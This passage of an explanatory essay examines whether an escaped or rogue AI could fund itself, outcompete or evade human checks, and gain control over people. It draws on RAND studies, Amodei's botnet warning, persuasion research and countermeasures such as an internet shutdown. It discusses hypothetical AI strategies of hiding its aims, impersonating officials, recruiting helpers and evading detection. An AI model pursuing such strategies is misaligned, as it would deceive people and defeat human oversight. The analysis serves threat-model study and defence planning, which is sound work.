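How rare they are matters a great deal for a takeover, and checks could make a large difference without being perfect. Suppose that avoiding the checks raises the price the AI pays for chips by half, so that a machine costs $21,900 a month. If each machine earns $20,000 a month, a population of 100 machines would shrink to 34 in a year, even if nobody shut any down. Without the extra cost, it would grow to 4,400.

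Who owns an agent's money also affects whether people can stop it. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which all copies share a wallet with the developer, who could cut off their funds by emptying it. Because developers want to be paid, they expect developers to prefer this arrangement at first, or a compromise in which each copy keeps some money and passes on part of its profit. So the first agents that support themselves may have an owner whom a court can find. Copies with fully independent wallets would be harder to stop, but unless the agents escaped, somebody would have to give up the profits to create them.

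Courts would struggle with an agent that had no owner. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could treat such an agent a little like a company, with money a court can freeze and a duty to carry insurance. They also want anyone who helped launch the agent or profited from it to remain liable, so that nobody could use its legal status to avoid blame. This might work for an agent that traded legally, but it would do little about one that hid its money, and anonymous developers may not fear a lawsuit much.

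Hayum wants to prevent sovereign agents, but also to prepare in case prevention fails. His eight recommendations include safe environments for studying such agents and new laws on identity checks, cybersecurity and payments, according to Digi24 and a Serbian news report, Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*. He also wants the United States to lead international efforts to limit the release of open-weight models. Ball disagrees with limiting their release. He doesn't think a ban would prevent sovereign agents, and suggests people may need open-weight models to defend themselves.

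Ball's argument would be more convincing if every sovereign agent were equally dangerous. A ban couldn't recall models that people have already downloaded, but it could keep stronger ones from agents that depend on free weights. However, it would also keep them from defenders who can't afford the leading companies' products.

### Competition and newer models

Even an AI that passed every check would have to compete with legal AI companies, which have better chips and bigger discounts, and which customers can sue if something goes wrong. Ball expects the market for small online jobs to become so competitive that sovereign agents would earn only enough to subsist. They might not earn even that, because if competition pushes the price of a task down to an efficient company's costs, an escaped AI whose costs are a third higher will lose money on every job.

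An AI could avoid competing with law-abiding companies by turning to crime. Ball expects many sovereign agents to commit or facilitate crime because the margins can be high. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to increase its revenue might drift into illegal work even if its developer never intended that. But crime draws the attention of people who want to shut the agent down, which moves it to the right in the table of machines as well as down. Human criminals can also use AI without having to give it a share of the profits. Ball is very unsure how much of the agents' work would be criminal and how many agents the market could support.

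Qu and colleagues also argue that an agent needn't be good at everything. It could survive on one narrow kind of profitable work, or run only when there was money to make. An agent that stops for a month pays only to store its weights, which is cheap. This is a good reply to the claim that sovereign agents can't survive at all, but a much weaker one to doubts about them growing in number, since a narrow market can support only a few.

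An escaped AI would also find it harder to cover its costs over time, because its competitors keep getting better models. Epoch AI found that the price of using a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of at least 9 a year. If an AI started out earning $30,000 a month per machine and the price of its work fell at that rate, its income would drop to the break-even point of $14,600 in just under four months. Cheaper chips and better software would give it more time only if it could keep up with the improvements.

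The AI could replace itself with a newer open-weight model, which would keep it only months behind the leading models. But the new model might not have the same goals, which is the problem that delayed Sable for three years. That would matter to an AI that wanted power for itself, though one that only wanted some task to continue might not care which model did the work. The AI could instead change its own code and keep the same model, but Qu and colleagues say that agents that modify themselves can easily lose abilities.

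### How much a self-funded population could do

An escaped AI that overcame all of this and made $100 million a year after its other expenses could rent 285 of the 16-chip machines, enough to run roughly 2,000 to 14,000 copies of itself. A company with 200,000 chips could run between 87,500 and 600,000 copies of the same model, and would probably have a better one. A training run the size of Grok 4's would cost the escaped AI seven years of income, so it would be very unlikely to catch up by building its own successor.

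Qu and colleagues warn against dismissing agents because they are few, since early malware and networks of hijacked computers were also marginal at first. A few thousand agents hacking without rest could do serious damage to hospitals or power grids, but taking control from people who have far more AI is much harder.

Agents inside an AI company have a cheaper option because the company would pay for their foothold. The largest one that Cotra imagines there, 10,000 agents, is within the range that $100 million would buy outside. METR's decision to give rogue replication lower priority therefore looks sensible. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess loss-of-control risks across the industry, and METR's 2026 assessment was about rogue deployments inside companies. Such a deployment might still benefit from a small group of copies outside, which would survive if the company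 found the rest.

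## Whether control of computers could become control over people

An AI could run 10,000 copies of itself, in its developer's data centre or on rented machines, and still have no power over anybody. To rule, it would have to get people to do what it wanted or learn to manage without them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, have examined the most extreme outcome, in which an AI kills everyone, and some of the ways people might fight back.

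### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to disprove the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing us, not whether it would try. They didn't count a collapse of society as extinction if it left survivors.

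They concluded that nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone. Even an AI that could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads couldn't hit everyone directly or make all farmland radioactive, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team was less confident about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 5,000 out of 8.2 billion, a disease would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. The team thought a combination of pathogens might be almost that lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them afterwards. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND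 wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length.

The third scenario was deliberate global warming. Carbon dioxide wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases would. The paper accepted this as a true extinction threat and a possible disproof of its hypothesis, but found it unclear how an AI would help to cause it. The quantity is smaller than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, but producing it would still take an enormous amount of industry, which would be hard to hide from international monitoring.

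In all three scenarios, the AI would have to aim for human extinction, control the relevant physical systems, keep running without human maintainers, and persuade or deceive people long enough to avoid being stopped. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because that would give up its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He would rather cut the number of nuclear warheads, restrict the strongest greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance, all of which would help even if AI never threatened anyone.

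The nuclear result is the most reliable of the three because it depends on physical quantities, such as the number of warheads and the area of farmland, that a clever plan can't change. The result on disease depends much more on what a very capable designer could do, and a team of three people can't have thought of everything. The team also notes that an AI could combine methods.

### Control before extinction

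Critics of the study replied that an AI wouldn't have to start by killing anyone. If it first gained lasting control of governments and armies, it could order factories to make whatever it wanted under a false pretext, and the inspectors would work for it. It could also set one part of the population against another, and past genocides show how many people a government can kill with simple weapons. The AI could take centuries over this, since by assumption nobody could remove it.

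In RAND's terms, control would give the AI access to physical systems and remove most of its need for secrecy. It would also give the AI time to build machines that could replace its human maintainers.

This is a good reply to anyone who finds RAND's conclusions comforting, but it assumes the hardest part, because an AI that already controls governments and armies has already taken over. The study doesn't discuss how an AI would get that far because RAND deliberately limited it to extinction. A pandemic that left a million survivors would not count as extinction, and a takeover could happen without any deaths. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against the plausibility of a takeover, although one item on its list, surviving without human maintainers, matters for both extinction and takeover.

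### An AI's dependence on human industry

An AI needs chips, electricity and repairs, and at present people provide all of them. According to RAND, if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI runs on would almost certainly shut down. On this argument, an AI that wrecked the economy would also lose what it needs to run.

Electricity would probably fail first. Gas-fired power stations need a constant supply of fuel, and a data centre's backup generators usually have enough fuel for a day or two. Chips last longer. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed for good each year, it would still have about a third of them after ten years (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). An AI with its own solar panels and batteries might keep some computers running for a long time. But it couldn't easily make new chips, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones, using parts from thousands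 of suppliers.

An AI could avoid this problem by ruling through people. Workers would go on running power stations and chip factories for their usual wages, and the AI would only need to control whoever gave the orders. Small groups have ruled large populations this way. Around 1900, about 1,000 officials of the Indian Civil Service, nearly all of them British, governed some 300 million people with the help of many Indian clerks, police and soldiers. But Britain had conquered the country first and could send more troops. An AI would need an equivalent of that army, unless people had already gradually handed most decisions over to it.

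An AI that ruled through people would also leave them with a way to resist. Engineers who knew that an AI was in charge could refuse to repair its data centres. The AI would have to keep its role secret from them, pay them well, or have other people force them to work.

An AI could also wait until robots could do the work it needs from people. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, fewer than one for every 700 workers, and most of them are arms fixed in one place. At the rate of a million robots a month in the *AI 2027* scenario, ten years of production would add 120 million, compared with a human workforce of about 3.5 billion. But an AI wouldn't need to replace everyone, because it would have no use for restaurants or schools. Nobody knows how many workers it would take just to keep producing chips and electricity.

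An AI could also make use of robots that people had bought. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of them might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It adds that existing robot security practices could help if companies applied them properly.

So the dependence argument is strong against a sudden attack like Skynet's and much weaker against a patient AI. But a patient AI would have to hide its aims for years.

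### Amodei's warning about the internet

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a much shorter timescale in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

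Amodei described what a swarm might be able to do between March and September 2027, but he didn't predict that one would do it. His swarm would also have to be more capable than the July agents and about as badly misaligned.

In January Amodei had made a larger claim with no such deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that he imagined a "country" of AIs with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, and thought it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to try. Running 50 million copies of the trillion-weight model used in the earlier estimates would take between 17 million and 114 million chips, and the world has about 20 million frontier AI chips. Amodei expected only millions of copies to be running by about 2027, each faster than a person, which is much more realistic.

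The July attack is his main evidence for the botnet, but some also comes from human criminals and security researchers. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that Google and Anthropic had just described hackers, some working for governments, who used swarms of agents to automate attacks. Researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

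A swarm might not need to attack most of the internet directly, since many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the total. Parametrix, which insures companies against such failures, put the losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Damage of $200 billion would be 37 times as much, but that is not obviously impossible for an attacker trying to cause harm.

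Many security experts think that taking over the entire internet is close to impossible. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that billions of devices connect through millions of routers from different manufacturers, with no central switch or single operating system to attack. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works for the security company SentinelOne and advises OpenAI on risk, attributes the Hugging Face attack to negligence rather than to an extraordinarily capable AI.

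The other common objection is that a swarm of AI agents needs large models and the chips to run them, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run because the victims own the machines. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that this requirement is a "clear leash". The owner of a commercial model can watch for attacks and cut the attacker off, and an attacker who uses an open model still has to pay for chips.

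An AI that depends on expensive chips could still sustain a large attack. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. At $40 an hour for a machine that runs 7 to 48 copies, running that many agents would cost between $14,400 and $96,000 a day. A government or a successful criminal gang could pay that for months, although the best models may cost more to run. Agents could also write ordinary malicious software that spreads and keeps control of devices by itself. The AI would then need its expensive chips only when defenders found a way to remove that software.

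Even if Amodei is right about the damage, the ability to break things wouldn't by itself give an AI control over people. In December 2015, hackers cut the electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored the supply within about six hours.

Threats have worked better than simple sabotage, at least for getting money. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days and paid a ransom in bitcoin worth $4.4 million. About a week later the group said it was closing down because it had lost its servers, and the US government recovered most of the bitcoin within a month.

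To rule people through hijacked computers, an AI would have to make a threat that people couldn't end by repairing their systems, make further demands, and check that people had obeyed. It would also have to survive the response, which would come from governments as well as the company it had threatened. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the computer Colossus manages this because it controls nuclear missiles and can't be switched off. A botnet would give an AI much less to threaten people with, and people would start replacing the hijacked machines as soon as they knew about them.

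A large attack could still do harm without giving the attacker control of a country. A hospital that lost its computers, for example, would face an emergency. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that his main worry is an industrial disaster caused by an out-of-control AI, not a takeover of the internet.

### Persuading people to help

An AI without robots could still get physical tasks done if it could persuade people to do them. Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026). They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

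This is much better evidence than a questionnaire because people handed over money. Given this evidence, it is hard to argue that an AI couldn't raise funds or win ordinary arguments. But it doesn't show whether an AI could get people to act against their own interests, for instance by sabotaging a power station, which is the question Narayanan and Kapoor raise.

An AI could make up for a low success rate by approaching many people. Suppose 10,000 copies of it each held one half-hour conversation after another, day and night. They would speak to 480,000 people a day. If only one person in 10,000 agreed to help with something plainly wrong, the AI would gain 48 helpers a day. But if one in 1,000 was alarmed enough to report the conversation, there would be 480 reports a day. To stay hidden, the AI would have to ask for things that seemed innocent, or choose carefully whom to approach.

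An AI could also pretend to be someone people already obey. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, told CBS News that an AI might impersonate people and issue false commands. In 2024 human fraudsters used a video call with fake versions of colleagues to get an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong to send them about $25 million. False orders work best when nobody checks them and one person can carry them out quickly. A general who received a strange order to arrest the government would have more reason than a finance clerk to check it, and would need thousands of soldiers to go along with it.

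### Laboratory work and Aum Shinrikyo

An AI might also try to use a weapon, as Sable does with its virus. It would need people or robots to do the laboratory work. The best experiment on whether AI models help people do such work is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them a series of real laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

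Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the central series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The study shows that written instructions are a poor substitute for practical skill. With only nine complete successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, so it doesn't show that AI is useless in a laboratory. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. An AI with money could also hire trained staff, who wouldn't need teaching but might ask what the work was for.

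Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had trained staff who did its work knowing what it was for. By the early 1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan, more abroad, and assets that some estimates put as high as $1 billion. Its members included graduates in chemistry, biology and engineering. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to rule Japan, and in 1990 he and 24 followers ran for parliament and all lost.

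The cult also had years of weak oversight. It became a registered religion in 1989, and the police were reluctant to investigate religious groups. That November its members murdered a lawyer who was working against it, along with his wife and baby son, and the police didn't solve the case until 1995.

Even with all this, the cult's attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths. Its nerve-gas attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than 20 people and injured thousands. The attacks were far smaller than the war Asahara had prophesied, and they brought him no power. The police arrested him less than two months after the subway attack, and Japan executed him in 2018.

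Such groups do not always fail. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former leaders of the cult for the Center for New American Security's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), judged the cult's biological programme a failure but thought its chemical programme more capable than the subway attack suggested. The cult rushed that attack because it expected a police raid, so many more people might have died if the police had taken longer to act.

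An AI could have given the Aum Shinrikyo cult better scientific advice, and it might have noticed mistakes that Asahara's followers were afraid to mention. If the results from 2025 still hold, it couldn't have supplied practical skill through a screen. The more basic problem for a takeover is that Aum's plan didn't explain why survivors of an attack would obey the attackers.

### What people could do about a rogue AI

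If a rogue AI is running in a known building, the easiest response is to cut the power. If it rents machines, the cloud companies can close its accounts. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a much worse case, in which the AI has spread around the world and threatens people on a catastrophic scale. He looks only at methods that the United States might use alone, at short notice, with worldwide effect.

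| Option | Intended effect | Main obstacle | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage electronics and power lines | Buildings protect much of the equipment inside | Power and communications fail, and other nuclear states may retaliate |
| Shutting down the internet | The AI's copies can't spread or coordinate | There is no single switch | Banking, public safety and traffic control are badly disrupted |
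| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the AI's computing power | The AI may learn to remove them | The programs may be hard to get rid of afterwards |
| "Hunter/killer" AI | Another AI finds and deletes the rogue copies | Limits that keep it safe may make it too weak | People may lose control of it too |

The nuclear option is the least attractive. Vermeer assumes that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other countries might think a nuclear war had started. The pulses could also do more harm to people than to the AI, since people would need their own computers and power stations to fight whatever was left of it.

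Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard. The United States could try to make the biggest network companies stop directing traffic, but many of them are outside the country. It could more easily turn off the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run those servers have their headquarters in the United States. Most names would probably stop working after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses instead.

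Governments could also disconnect parts of the internet, but they couldn't cut all of it, because there are more than 1,000 sites where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange sites and some key cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Doing so would slow the AI's copies down without removing any of them, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

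A shutdown would quickly become expensive. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, or $330 billion a day. If a shutdown cut that by a tenth, it would cost $33 billion a day and about $200 billion in six days, which is the lower end of the damage Amodei feared from the botnet.

Vermeer considers the AI tools more promising, though still highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to steal or rent computing power in small amounts. This could be a big advantage, since a large AI company can run many more copies than an escaped AI could. But people would have to trust the hunter, which is difficult if it comes from the same family of models as the rogue AI.

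He suggests trying AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the nuclear option only as a last resort. The first two may conflict, because a hunter/killer AI would need the internet to reach the rogue copies.

Vermeer concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to be reliable, so preventing such an emergency matters most. He also wants governments to plan together in advance so that less damaging local and national responses are possible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

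Real advisers would first have to work out whether an AI was responsible. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the American aviation regulator. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence could be the cause, although Mullin was 98 per cent certain the failures weren't cyberattacks. Investigators traced the regulator's problem to a router installation, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug.
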